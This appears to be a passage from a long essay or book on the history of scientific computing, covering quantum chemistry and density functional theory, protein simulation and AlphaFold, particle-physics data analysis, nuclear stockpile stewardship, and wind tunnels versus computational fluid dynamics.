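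Most of the work is calculating the integrals. Ten functions give 1,540 distinct integrals and 20 give 22,155, about 14 times as many. When the number of functions is large, the count rises roughly as its fourth power, so each doubling multiplies the count by nearly 16.

Hartree–Fock usually recovers about 99 percent of a molecule's energy. The rest, which chemists call correlation energy, comes from the way electrons avoid each other from moment to moment, and is about as large as the energies of chemical bonds. Chemists developed several methods to recover it. A form of coupled-cluster theory known as CCSD(T) became the standard for high accuracy, but the computation it requires grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size.

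Doubling the size of the molecule takes 16 times as much computation with Hartree–Fock and 128 times as much with CCSD(T). If computers become 1,000 times as fast, the largest practical molecule can be 5.6 times as large with Hartree–Fock but only 2.7 times as large with CCSD(T). Modern programs reduce this steep growth in computation for large molecules by skipping integrals too small to matter.

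In 1965 the chemist John Pople drew a graph of the accuracy of calculations against the number of electrons. Most of his colleagues worked near the two ends of the curve, calculating small molecules accurately or large ones crudely, as Zangwill (2014) describes in *The education of Walter Kohn and the creation of density functional theory*. In 1970 Pople's group released Gaussian, a free program that solved the Hartree–Fock equations for molecules. Zangwill cites a 2001 estimate that chemists used later versions for 90 percent of all quantum chemistry calculations. But the program's wide availability did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and molecule size. Preuss judges that forty years after Dirac's remark about insoluble equations, the situation had improved only a little.

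### Density instead of electrons

The physicist Walter Kohn found a way around the trade-off while studying disordered metal alloys. In 1964 he and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the density of electrons in a system's lowest-energy state determines all its other properties. The density is the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. A full description of the ten electrons in a water molecule depends on 30 coordinates, so a table with ten values for each coordinate would have 10³⁰ entries. The density depends on only three coordinates, so its table would have 1,000 entries.

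The chemist E. Bright Wilson gave a simple reason to believe the theorem for molecules. Adding up the density over all space gives the number of electrons. The density also has a sharp peak at each nucleus, and the steepness of the peak gives the nucleus's charge. Someone who knew only the density could therefore identify the molecule.

The proof did not provide a practical way to calculate the energy. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Sham supplied one by replacing the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not repel each other but have the same density. The energy then splits into four parts:

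*energy = kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion of the charge cloud with itself + exchange–correlation energy*

A computer can calculate the first three directly. The last is a small share of the total, and nobody has a usable exact formula for it. Chemists call an approximation to it a functional because it turns a whole density into a single number.

Kohn and Sham's own approximation treats each small region of a molecule as if it belonged to a uniform gas of electrons. For exchange, ignoring spin, this gives

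*exchange energy = −0.739 × density^(4/3), added up over all of space*

in the units that chemists use for atoms. Correlation has no formula this simple. In 1980 David Ceperley and Berni Alder, one of the physicists who had simulated freezing spheres, calculated it for the uniform gas with a Monte Carlo method.

Density functional theory uses the same kind of loop as Hartree–Fock. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with simple functionals the computation grows only as the cube of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes eight times as much.

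### Why chemists waited until 1992

Kohn later said that theoretical chemists' initial response to the theory was zero. Zangwill writes that nearly all of them believed no theory based on electron density alone could be right. Kohn and Sham had not encouraged them either, because they did not expect their approximation to describe chemical bonds accurately.

Some chemists did try a close relative called Xα in the 1970s, because it was faster than Hartree–Fock and could handle larger molecules. The common version crudely surrounded each atom with a sphere and treated the potential between the spheres as flat, like a muffin tin. It predicted that the water molecule is straight, when it is bent, and got other properties wrong too. Casida recounts that many chemists were put off by the experience and went back to the older methods.

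Axel Becke, a Canadian physicist, separated errors in the theory from errors caused by the shortcuts. For his 1981 doctorate he wrote a program that solved the Xα equations for two-atom molecules to high numerical accuracy, so any remaining disagreement with experiment had to come from the theory. In 1986 he used this approach to test Kohn and Sham's approximation on 13 molecules. The approximation gave good bond lengths, with a typical error of about 0.03 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). But it greatly overestimated the energies needed to break the molecules apart, typically by about a third of the strength of the carbon–carbon bond in ethane.

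Becke therefore worked on the functional, and in 1988 he published one that accounts for how steeply the electron density changes from point to point. Chengteh Lee, Weitao Yang and Robert Parr published a companion functional for correlation in the same year. Becke also replaced the muffin tin with overlapping regions around each atom, a scheme that nearly all quantum chemistry programs now use.

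Chemists still had to be persuaded to use density functional theory, and Pople's opinion mattered most. At an early meeting he had asked Becke why the theory failed for the simplest molecule, hydrogen with one electron removed. The question annoyed Becke, who told him to use Hartree–Fock instead. The two met again in 1991 at a congress in Menton, France, and Becke later called their lunch there the most important of his career. About a year later Pople's group tested the new functionals on 32 molecules and found that the best of them outperformed methods that needed more computation. Gaussian and a Cambridge program, CADPAC, both added density functional theory in 1992, and the energies they calculated agreed to eight decimal places. Use among chemists then grew exponentially. Kohn and Pople shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

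The best-known functional, B3LYP, came about partly by improvisation. In 1993 Becke proposed mixing in some Hartree–Fock exchange, using three numbers he had fitted to experimental data. Gaussian's programmers had not yet coded one component of his functional, so Mike Frisch substituted Lee, Yang and Parr's functional and kept Becke's numbers. Frisch found that this version worked slightly better for molecules than the original, though Becke complained about the change.

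Chemists held back from density functional theory from 1965 to 1992. They took it up because the functionals improved, someone they trusted tested it, and a program they already used included it. A shortage of computing power cannot explain the delay, because density functional calculations needed less of it than the accurate methods chemists preferred. Casida remembers Becke doing most of his work on a single desktop workstation. The theory also did not exist when electronic computers arrived, and Zangwill finds no evidence that anyone besides its originators was close to it in 1963.

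### How accurate the calculations are

Chemists usually call an error below about one kilocalorie per mole "chemical accuracy". That is small compared with the strength of the carbon–carbon bond in ethane, about 88 kilocalories per mole, but even an error this small can greatly change a predicted reaction rate, because rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 5.1 changes it more than 5,000-fold.

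Luise and colleagues compared functionals on a standard collection of test problems. Their own, Skala, is a learned functional from Microsoft, and ωB97M-V had the lowest overall error among the conventional functionals they tested. Errors are in kilocalories per mole:

| Test | B3LYP | ωB97M-V | Skala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, weighted | 6.38 | 3.23 | 2.80 |
| Separating molecules into atoms | 3.21 | 2.08 | 1.50 |
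| Reaction barriers | 5.10 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Problems sensitive to self-interaction | 18.05 | 10.75 | 12.68 |

The last row measures the fault behind Pople's question, which is that a program calculating the repulsion of the charge cloud with itself includes each electron repelling itself. Hartree–Fock exchange cancels this self-repulsion exactly, but most functionals cancel only part of it. Functionals also have trouble with the weak attraction between molecules that share no bond, and with molecules in which several arrangements of electrons have nearly the same energy. Users choose among hundreds of functionals, often by checking which did best on similar problems. Luise and colleagues add that computer searches for new molecules and materials often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

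Skala replaces the handmade formula for the exchange–correlation energy with a neural network of about 385,000 adjustable values and leaves the rest of the Kohn–Sham calculation unchanged. The team trained its current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had calculated with methods as accurate as CCSD(T). Chemists therefore run the seventh-power calculations on small molecules to create the training data, and the computation needed to use Skala still grows only as the cube of a molecule's size. Skala's error fell as the team added more varied training data.

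On a separate set of 200 small molecules, Skala's average error was 1.23 kilocalories, or 0.92 for the 183 that, like its training data, have one dominant arrangement of electrons. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) points out that Skala's training did not target excited states, and that an earlier learned functional, DM21, often failed to reach a stable answer for molecules containing transition metals. In *XC100* (2026), Skala reached a stable answer for 97 of 100 atoms and molecules. Luise and colleagues wrote that no learned functional had yet come into wide use. By September 2026, programmers had built Skala into CP2K, a program for both molecules and solids (*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*, 2026).

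### Moving a protein one femtosecond at a time

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds of them, that folds into a particular shape. Following its electrons as it moves through water would take far too long, even with density functional theory. Researchers instead use a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms, and fit its parameters to quantum calculations and experiments on small molecules. They then compute how the atoms move using molecular dynamics, the method Alder and Wainwright had used for hard spheres. Aneesur Rahman applied it to liquid argon in 1964 and, with Frank Stillinger, to water in 1971.

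Each step has four parts:

1. Start with the position and velocity of every atom, including those in the surrounding water.
2. Add up the forces on each atom from its chemical bonds, from the short-range attraction and repulsion of nearby atoms, and from electric charges.
3. Use Newton's law to turn the force into an acceleration.
4. Move every atom forward by one short time step, and start again.

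In symbols that a programmer would recognise,

*acceleration = force ÷ mass*

*new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × time step*

*new position = old position + new velocity × time step*

Each time step in a simulation of a moving protein can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating a microsecond therefore takes about a billion steps, and a millisecond takes about a trillion. The fastest proteins fold in microseconds, but many changes that matter in biology take milliseconds or longer.

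Adding processors gives only a limited speedup. A thousand processors can share the atoms of a large system, but they cannot compute different time steps at once, because each step needs the positions from the step before. Shaw, Dror and colleagues make this point in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, which presents a computer they built only for molecular dynamics.

| Year | Protein | Simulated time |
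|---|---|---|
| 1977 | BPTI, without water | about 9 picoseconds |
| 1998 | Villin fragment | 1 microsecond |
| 2008 | WW domain | 10 microseconds |
| 2009 | BPTI, in water | 1,031 microseconds |

BPTI is a small protein from cattle that blocks a digestive enzyme. Villin and the WW domain are other popular test cases. The 1998 run, by Yong Duan and Peter Kollman, took two months of computing, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. Anton, which D. E. Shaw Research in New York completed in 2008, had 512 chips with circuits designed to calculate the forces between pairs of atoms. It could simulate more than 15 microseconds a day, roughly 100 times as much as the best general-purpose machines could. The millisecond run still took about 100 days, Bio-IT World reported in *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010). That run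 covered about 100 million times as much simulated time as the first run in 1977.

### What the long simulations got right

Protein simulations were limited by the accuracy of their force fields as well as by computer speed. The 2008 simulation of the WW domain ran on a supercomputer for more than three months, and the protein never reached its known shape. Later work traced the failure to the force field, so a faster machine with the same force field would probably have failed too.

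Shaw and colleagues (2010) used a corrected force field for the folding runs in *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins*. They started FiP35, a fast-folding version of the WW domain, as a fully stretched chain, and it folded to within about one ångström of the crystal structure. In two further runs of 100 microseconds each, the protein folded and unfolded 15 times in all. The average folding time was 10 ± 3 microseconds, compared with 14 measured in experiments. One hairpin-shaped bend always formed before the other, whereas several earlier studies based on shorter simulations had found multiple folding routes.

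Other results were less accurate. The simulated protein's melting temperature was about 40 degrees too high. The team also changed single amino acids and calculated how much each change weakened the protein. Five of these changes had been measured in a related protein. The calculations came within 0.2 kilocalories per mole of the measurements for three of them and were off by a full kilocalorie for the other two. In the millisecond run, BPTI switched among a few long-lived shapes. Experiments supported the two most common ones, but the simulation got their proportions wrong. The team attributed this to an energy error of a few times the thermal energy, which was within the expected accuracy of the force field.

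The following year, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues extended the work in *How fast-folding proteins fold*. They used a single force field to simulate twelve proteins with different structures, which repeatedly folded to their known shapes in runs of 100 microseconds to a millisecond. This is strong evidence that the force field applies generally, although the team chose it after comparing several with experimental data, as Lindorff-Larsen (2011) explained in a Cambridge talk.

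All twelve proteins were small and folded quickly. *Current MD forcefields fail to capture key features of protein structure* (2020) found 15 proteins that researchers had folded by simulation, none with more than 80 amino acids. For proteins with up to about 35 amino acids, the simulated structure was within about one ångström of the measured one, but the error reached about five ångströms for some with more than 55.

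Faster hardware made long simulations practical, once the force fields were good enough for the results to be useful. Better methods then reduced the need for such hardware. Researchers at UC San Diego found the same five long-lived shapes of the protein BPTI with a graphics card that cost about $500, using a technique that pushes the protein out of shapes it has already settled into.

Some newer force fields are machine-learned models, trained on quantum calculations to predict energies and forces without the fixed formulas of older force fields. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes rapid progress toward universal versions that cover many kinds of atoms and materials. Most of their training data come from density functional theory, and Luise and colleagues warn that force fields trained on such data inherit the theory's errors.

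### AlphaFold and the shape without the motion

Biologists often want only the final shape of a protein. More than six decades ago, Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence of amino acids determines this shape. In principle, then, a long enough simulation could find the shape of any protein that folds on its own. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape without simulating the folding.

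AlphaFold's developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured. The program receives a protein's sequence and those of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other. The network combines such clues to predict the atoms' coordinates. In a blind test in 2020, the second version predicted most of the structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them. John Jumper, who led its development, had co-authored the 2010 Anton study.

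The wait ended with the combination of data and a neural network able to learn from them. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) credits the success as much to experimental infrastructure and data sharing as to the algorithm. Most of the archived protein structures came from X-ray crystallography, which Kendrew used to determine the structure of myoglobin in the 1950s. Computers helped produce these data long before they could predict structures well enough to replace the measurements.

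A predicted structure does not show how the protein reaches its shape, how long this takes or which other shapes it passes through. Griffié and colleagues add that it does not explain how folding competes with the clumping of misfolded proteins, which matters in several diseases. Simulation can address some of these questions. In the BPTI run, one water molecule typically stayed trapped inside the protein for about 14 microseconds, then escaped within a few picoseconds through a pocket that briefly opened at the surface. Shaw's group has also simulated beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, binding to their target protein.

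Skala and AlphaFold were both trained on known answers. Microsoft's researchers could calculate most of the answers for Skala, because chemists know the equation for electrons and have slow, reliable ways of solving it for small molecules. AlphaFold's developers depended on about half a century of laboratory work. Neither calculation nor experiment yet provides good enough data on how proteins move. Griffié and colleagues note that the field has no comparable archive of measured folding pathways, and simulated pathways are only as accurate as their force fields.

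## Whether simulation replaced experiments: particle physics, nuclear tests and wind tunnels

Computed weather forecasts did not replace experiments, because nobody can experiment on tomorrow's weather. Scientists in other fields already had working tests and could ask whether computers would make those tests unnecessary. Particle physicists used computers to do far more experiments than before. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons and came to rely on simulation and laboratory work. Aircraft makers now test fewer wings in wind tunnels but still need the tunnels.

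### From a trail of bubbles to a particle

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, often hydrogen, on the verge of boiling. A charged particle that crosses it leaves a trail of bubbles, which cameras photograph from several angles. A magnetic field bends the trail, and the bend reveals the particle's momentum. For a particle with the same amount of charge as an electron,

*momentum = 0.3 × magnetic field × radius of the curve*

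with momentum in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the field in teslas and the radius in metres. A track with a radius of two metres in a field of 1.5 teslas belongs to a particle with a momentum of 0.9 GeV.

In 1955 Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, asked the US government to fund a hydrogen bubble chamber 72 inches long, when the largest in operation measured four inches. His proposal included a measuring machine. Alvarez (1966) recalled in *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers* that the groups he knew that used cloud chambers, an older kind of detector, measured only one or two events a day, and that he was sure nobody would fund a large chamber unless he could show a way to measure faster.

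Rosenfeld, in *Digital Computer Analysis of Data from Hydrogen Bubble Chambers at Berkeley*, describes how the group worked soon after the big chamber started up in 1959:

1. Technicians or physicists looked through the film for interesting collisions.
2. A physicist or a trained technician sketched each one, numbered its tracks and noted which particles might have made them.
3. An operator projected the film with a machine called the Franckenstein, after its designer Jack Franck. The machine kept each track centred while the operator moved along it, pressing a button about once a second to record the position.
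4. A program called PANG combined two views into points in space and fitted a curve to them, which gave the particle's momentum and direction.
5. A program called KICK tested each guess about the particles by checking whether energy and momentum balanced at the point where the tracks met.

The last step could also reveal a particle that left no bubbles because it had no electric charge. If the visible particles do not balance, the missing amounts give the mass of the invisible one:

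*mass = √(missing energy² − missing momentum²)*

With 1.2 GeV of energy and 0.44 GeV of momentum missing, the mass is about 1.116 GeV, which identifies a particle called the lambda.

A collision with six tracks took about ten minutes to measure, of which the machine spent only two following tracks. The rest went on chores such as winding film and reading the sketch. The computer then needed only about half a minute for an average event, so people were the bottleneck. Rosenfeld put the analysis programs' running cost at 40 cents per event, compared with about $10 for the accelerator. By 1963 physicists could take photographs 10 to 100 times faster than they could analyse them, according to Hough's *Fast Analysis System for Bubble Chamber Data* (1963).

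### Should people stay in the loop?

Paul Hough and Brian Powell wanted computers to take over as much of the work as possible. In 1959 they began designing a new measuring machine at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Powell explains in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* that a spot of light 0.015 millimetres wide swept across each photograph about 1,500 times. Whenever the spot crossed something dark, the machine sent the position to a computer.

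A bubble chamber photograph produced 15,000 to 40,000 such positions, most of them unrelated to the collision of interest. A person therefore marked three rough points on each track beforehand. The program drew a curve through them and kept only the positions close to it. Spark chambers, in which sparks between metal plates mark a particle's path, gave simpler pictures, and the program could process some of these without human help.

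Alvarez's group took a different approach with a machine called the Spiral Reader. The operator found the point where the tracks met and centred the machine on it, and the machine measured all the tracks leading away from it. If two tracks crossed at a small angle, the operator marked an extra point to help the program tell them apart.

| Method | Typical rate | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud chamber, before 1955 | 1–2 events a day | Everything |
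| Conventional measuring machine | about 10 events an hour | Found events and followed each track |
| CERN flying spot, bubble chamber film | 70 events an hour | Found events and marked three points per track |
| Spiral Reader, 1966 | 100–120 events an hour | Found events and centred the machine |
| CERN flying spot, simplest spark chamber film | 1,200–1,800 pictures an hour | Loaded the film |

These rates overstate the improvement. On the best runs, one Spiral Reader operator measured more than 150 events an hour, but Alvarez's group as a whole measured about five per employee hour, because most of the staff searched film, supervised or kept the work moving. Still, the group's annual output doubled every 1.6 years from 1960 to 1966, and American laboratories together reached about two million events a year. Alvarez estimated that his group would have needed about 1,000 employees to measure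 a million events a year with the older machines.

The automatic measurements were about as reliable as those made by hand. Powell reports that CERN measured 691 bubble chamber events both ways and found that 23 gave conflicting interpretations. The automatic measurement was wrong in 11 of these and the hand measurement in seven, and the team had not resolved the other five. With numbers this small, the difference between 11 and seven could easily be chance.

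Recognising what was in a picture was harder. Powell warned that if a pattern lay just outside the region the program searched, the program would report that nothing was there. Hough was more optimistic. He argued that once a recognition program worked at all, every faster computer would speed it up automatically.

Alvarez doubted that automatic scanning would come in time to matter, and he did not want it to replace people. His example was the discovery of Pluto, in which the observer looked at two photographs of the same stars in quick alternation and immediately saw the one point that had moved. A computer would have had to measure and compare hundreds of thousands of stars. Galison (1999) adds in *Author's Response* that Alvarez expected the most important discoveries to be completely unknown things, which he thought people would always recognise better than machines.

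Galison (1992), in *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, describes the dispute as also being about what it meant to be a physicist. People at CERN joked about this too. Beck (1964), in *Computers at CERN*, mentions a rumour that IEP, the initials of their hand-operated measuring machines, stood for "instrument for the elimination of physicists".

Alvarez was largely right about bubble chamber film. A library record of CERN's *The PDP-10 computer at the hearth of the ERASME complex* (1974) describes a newer measuring machine that was still not fully automatic. CERN's two-metre chamber alone produced more than 40 million photographs. CERN's *Tracing particles* shows a technician, Madeleine Znoy, examining film from a later chamber by eye in 1976.

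But physicists then replaced film with electronic detectors, in which a passing particle sets off electrical signals that go straight to a computer. Computers still could not interpret images as well as people, but they no longer needed to because there were no photographs to search. Beck describes an early step in this direction, a spark chamber with microphones that located each spark by the time its sound took to arrive.

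Easier analysis also changed which experiments physicists chose to do. Kowarski (1972), in *Computers, Why?*, describes experiments that depended on a whole population of events instead of a few striking photographs. He argues that physicists came to need these experiments because they knew they had the means to do them. Larger accelerators also contributed, but millions of extra collisions would have been of little use if nobody could measure them.

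### Throwing away nearly every collision

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that began physics runs at high energy in 2010, computers choose which collisions to keep, using a filter that physicists call the trigger. In 2012 bunches of protons crossed about 20 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Fast electronics selected up to 100,000 crossings a second that showed signs such as an energetic photon. Programs on thousands of processors then examined these more closely and kept a few hundred a second for prompt analysis, roughly one in 50,000 of the original crossings.

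The trigger raises Alvarez's concern in a new form, because it permanently discards anything its designers did not think to look for. To limit the risk, the teams also record some crossings at random and use many selection rules. They can still miss a rare, unexpected event that satisfies none of the rules.

After the trigger, the data go to the CERN data centre and then to the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which links computing centres in dozens of countries. According to CERN's *Computing*, the grid is arranged in tiers and gives thousands of physicists access to the data in near real time. Large national centres keep copies and reprocess the data, while universities and smaller laboratories do much of the simulation and final analysis.

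The LHC's final physics collisions before a four-year upgrade took place on 14 June 2026. *Final collisions, new horizons* (Pralavorio, 2026) reports that the collider had by then delivered 54 million billion proton collisions each to ATLAS and CMS. The four main experiments had produced about 4,500 papers and discovered more than 85 new particles made of quarks. The stored data passed one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, around the start of 2026. heise online's *Milestone at the Large Hadron Collider* says that most of the data is stored on 60,000 magnetic tapes and that more than half of it came from the previous three years.

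CERN expects to store and process ten times as much data over the next decade. The upgraded collider, due in 2030, will need several times more storage and computing than a constant budget is expected to buy. In 1964, Beck quoted a CERN director who warned that computing time might one day limit experiments as much as accelerator time did.

### What computing contributed to the Higgs boson

ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. At the energies of that time, about one collision in a few billion produced a Higgs boson, and only about one Higgs in 440 decayed into two photons, one of the clearest signs of it. The mass of whatever produced a pair of photons is

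*mass = √(2 × energy₁ × energy₂ × (1 − cos θ))*

where θ is the angle between them. Two photons of 62.5 GeV that fly off in opposite directions give 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. KICK had relied on the same laws of energy and momentum half a century earlier.

Most photon pairs don't come from Higgs decays, so the teams looked for a small bump at one mass on top of a smooth background. They used Monte Carlo simulations of the collisions and detectors to predict the bump's size and width. But they estimated the background by fitting a smooth curve to the real data, because they trusted this more than a simulated background.

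Rolf Heuer, then CERN's director-general, credited the computing grid, along with the accelerator and the detectors, for the discovery of the Higgs boson. Without the grid, the teams could not have processed the data and the simulated collisions within weeks. But simulation alone could not have found the particle. The theory did not fix its mass or guarantee that it existed, so physicists had to collide protons to find out.

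### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992, and a moratorium became law the following month. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* recounts that the weapons laboratories and the military wanted to resume testing, while others wanted a permanent ban. Victor Reis, an official at the Department of Energy, argued that the country had already exploded about 1,000 nuclear bombs and that a few more would reveal little about the weapons it had. As a compromise, he proposed a research programme difficult enough to keep the laboratories scientifically strong.

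President Clinton adopted the plan, called stockpile stewardship, in 1995. Its main task was to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASCI White*, the laboratories had to rely on non-nuclear experiments, data from past tests and detailed simulations. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes this as a shift in the basis for confidence from explosions to validated simulation. Experiments with plutonium continued in Nevada, but they were subcritical, meaning they could not start a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

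Simple statistics support Reis's argument. If a device works 95 percent of the time, the chance that it succeeds in every one of *n* independent tests is

*0.95ⁿ*

Engineers who knew nothing else about a nuclear device would need at least 59 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident that it was at least 95 percent reliable, because a device that was exactly 95 percent reliable would have just under a 5 percent chance of passing all 59. A single successful explosion would show that one specimen worked. It could still give scientists measurements to compare with a simulation, and a single failure might expose a serious fault.

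### A deadline set by retirement

The programme needed much faster computers. Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998) gives the speed at the time as 1.8 teraflops (trillion arithmetic operations a second) and the planners' target as at least 100 teraflops by 2004. Meeting the target required doubling the speed about once a year.

The planners chose 2004 so that the simulations would be ready while at least half of the designers and engineers with test experience still worked at the laboratories. Only these people could judge new results against the old tests. A weak program had mattered less before 1992, because designers had little need to be efficient "as long as Mother Nature got to vote", in the words of Livermore's article.

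ASCI Red, the programme's first machine, was also the first computer to reach one teraflops, according to Sandia Lab News' *The transformative national security impact of early parallel computers* (2024). Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos later used its successor, ASCI White, to run the first three-dimensional simulations of a complete nuclear weapon explosion. Livermore's BlueGene/L passed 100 teraflops in 2005, a year after the target date. El Capitan, which the laboratory dedicated in January 2025, sustains about 1.8 exaflops, a million times the 1998 figure.

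The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship. In 2024 Congress provided about $19 billion for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, but much of that paid for refurbishing weapons and building factories, so the increase does not measure the cost of doing without tests.

### The experiments that simulation needed

The laboratories also needed new experiments to check the programs. The largest was the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion. It aims 192 laser beams at a tiny target to squeeze and heat hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. Simulations had suggested that by about 2012 it could reach ignition, defined here as releasing more fusion energy than the lasers deliver, but the early experiments fell far short.

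The National Ignition Facility reached ignition on 5 December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that then released 3.15. Over the preceding decade, scientists had improved the targets, the laser pulses and the models. Critics of stewardship can point out that leading weapons laboratories, with some of the world's fastest computers, had made a seriously wrong prediction. Defenders can reply that the facility was built to create conditions nobody had produced in a laboratory, whereas simulations of existing weapons can draw on decades of test data. Both points are fair, and they suggest that simulations deserve less trust the further a weapon departs from tested designs.

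Since the early 2000s the laboratories have summarised their confidence by comparing margins with uncertainties:

*confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty*

Suppose a pump must deliver at least 100 litres a minute and a simulation predicts 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is two. A ratio well above one is reassuring, but only if the engineers have estimated the uncertainty honestly and not left out an important source of error. Experts from one laboratory therefore review the work of another. Each year the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command also give the government their views on the stockpile and on whether it requires a nuclear test.

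### The argument over testing since 2025

Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015) reports that officials said they understood nuclear weapons better than they had during the testing era. They were speaking at an anniversary of their own programme, so this is not an independent judgement. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2022), which runs the weapons laboratories, admits that success was "far from certain" when the work began.

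In a 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, argued that the United States should test new nuclear weapons in the real world instead of relying on computer models. Some arms control advocates have also attacked the programme, arguing that the laboratories could keep old weapons reliable without the programme's expensive science, by inspecting them and remaking worn parts to the original specifications.

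On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or tests of missiles and other equipment. Three days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the tests under discussion were "noncritical" and would not involve nuclear explosions. The laboratories had been doing work of that kind throughout the moratorium.

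The technical case for a test explosion is strongest for a new design, because less of the existing test data is relevant to simulating it, and weaker for the existing stockpile. The Department of Energy has estimated that it would need two to three years to prepare an underground test with enough instruments to help scientists check their simulation programs. It could carry out a simpler test sooner, mainly as a political signal. Opponents add that other countries would probably resume testing if the United States did. China has carried out only a few dozen tests, so it could gain more new data from each one than the United States would.

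### The forecast that wind tunnels would give way

In a wind tunnel, engineers blow air past a model of an aircraft and measure the forces on it. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates the flow instead. Pradeep Raj, an aeronautical engineer, points out in lecture notes from 2024 that both use the same three steps: building a model, blowing air on it, and gathering and interpreting the data, though in CFD the model and the air are numerical.

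In 1975 Dean Chapman, Hans Mark and Melvin Pirtle of NASA's Ames Research Center predicted in *Computers vs. Wind Tunnels for Aerodynamic Flow Simulations* that computers would begin to replace wind tunnels in aircraft design within about a decade. They expected tunnels to become secondary.

Their argument was reasonable. A tunnel has walls that disturb the flow and a support that holds the model, and most tunnels cannot reproduce the full conditions of flight. These limits are expensive to remove. The limits of CFD came mostly from slow computers with small memories, and computers were improving rapidly. A computer could also simulate conditions that no tunnel could create. NASA engineers used computers this way for the Galileo probe, which entered Jupiter's atmosphere in 1995 at about 47 kilometres a second.

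The probe also showed the risk of relying on calculation. Sensors in its heat shield recorded less erosion at the nose than engineers had predicted, but more along the sides. The shield survived because it had a safety margin.

### Why turbulence got in the way

Air close to an aircraft's skin breaks up into swirls, which break up into smaller swirls until friction stops them. How small they get depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with the friction inside it:

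*Reynolds number = speed × length ÷ viscosity*

Here viscosity means the air's stickiness divided by its density. A wing five metres from front to back, moving at 250 metres a second through the thin air at cruising height, has a Reynolds number of about 30 million. The swirls range from metres across to small fractions of a millimetre.

To calculate all of them directly, a program needs a grid fine enough for the smallest. In a standard estimate, the number of grid points grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4 and the number of time steps as the power 3/4:

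*work ∝ (Reynolds number)³*

A flow with ten times the Reynolds number takes about 1,000 times as much computing. In 2000 Philippe Spalart, a turbulence specialist at Boeing, estimated that a full calculation for an airliner would need about 10¹⁶ grid points and would not become feasible until around 2080.

Engineers avoid this by calculating the average flow and adding a turbulence model, a set of formulas for the combined effect of the swirls. Researchers fit the numbers in these formulas to experiments on simpler flows. The method works well when air follows the wing smoothly, as in normal cruising flight. It is much less reliable when the air separates from the surface, as when the aircraft is close to stalling or has its flaps down for landing. A faster computer does not correct a wrong turbulence model, but it does let engineers calculate the larger swirls directly and model only the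 small ones. Near the surface of a wing, even this requires very large computations.

Chapman and his colleagues were right that CFD would become central to design, and Hashagen describes CFD as a model for computational methods in other fields. But the replacement they predicted had not happened by 1985, and in 2012 NASA was still weighing the merits of CFD and wind tunnels in a report, *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, eds., 2012).

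### How aircraft makers divide the work

Aircraft makers now use CFD to compare many shapes and reject the poor ones before building a model. Boeing has said that it tested about 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, developed around 1980, and about 11 for the 787, about 25 years later. Some of the reduction came from the engineers' greater experience, but CFD also let them examine wings without building them.

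The surviving designs still spend thousands of hours in tunnels, partly because tunnels can produce large amounts of data quickly. Suppose engineers need the forces on an aircraft at every combination of 50 speeds, 30 angles and 20 control-surface settings, which makes 30,000 combinations. If each simulation takes an hour, one computer would need nearly three and a half years to run them all. A tunnel that records a measurement every ten seconds could finish in about 83 hours, once technicians had built and installed the model. A company can run many simulations at once, but it has to pay for the extra computers.

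Wind tunnels and CFD compete for some of the work, but each also makes the other more accurate. Engineers use tunnels to check CFD in the conditions where turbulence models are weakest, and they use CFD to correct tunnel measurements for the effects of the walls and the support. Flight tests come afterward, and regulators still require them for much of an aircraft's certification.

### Why the outcomes differed

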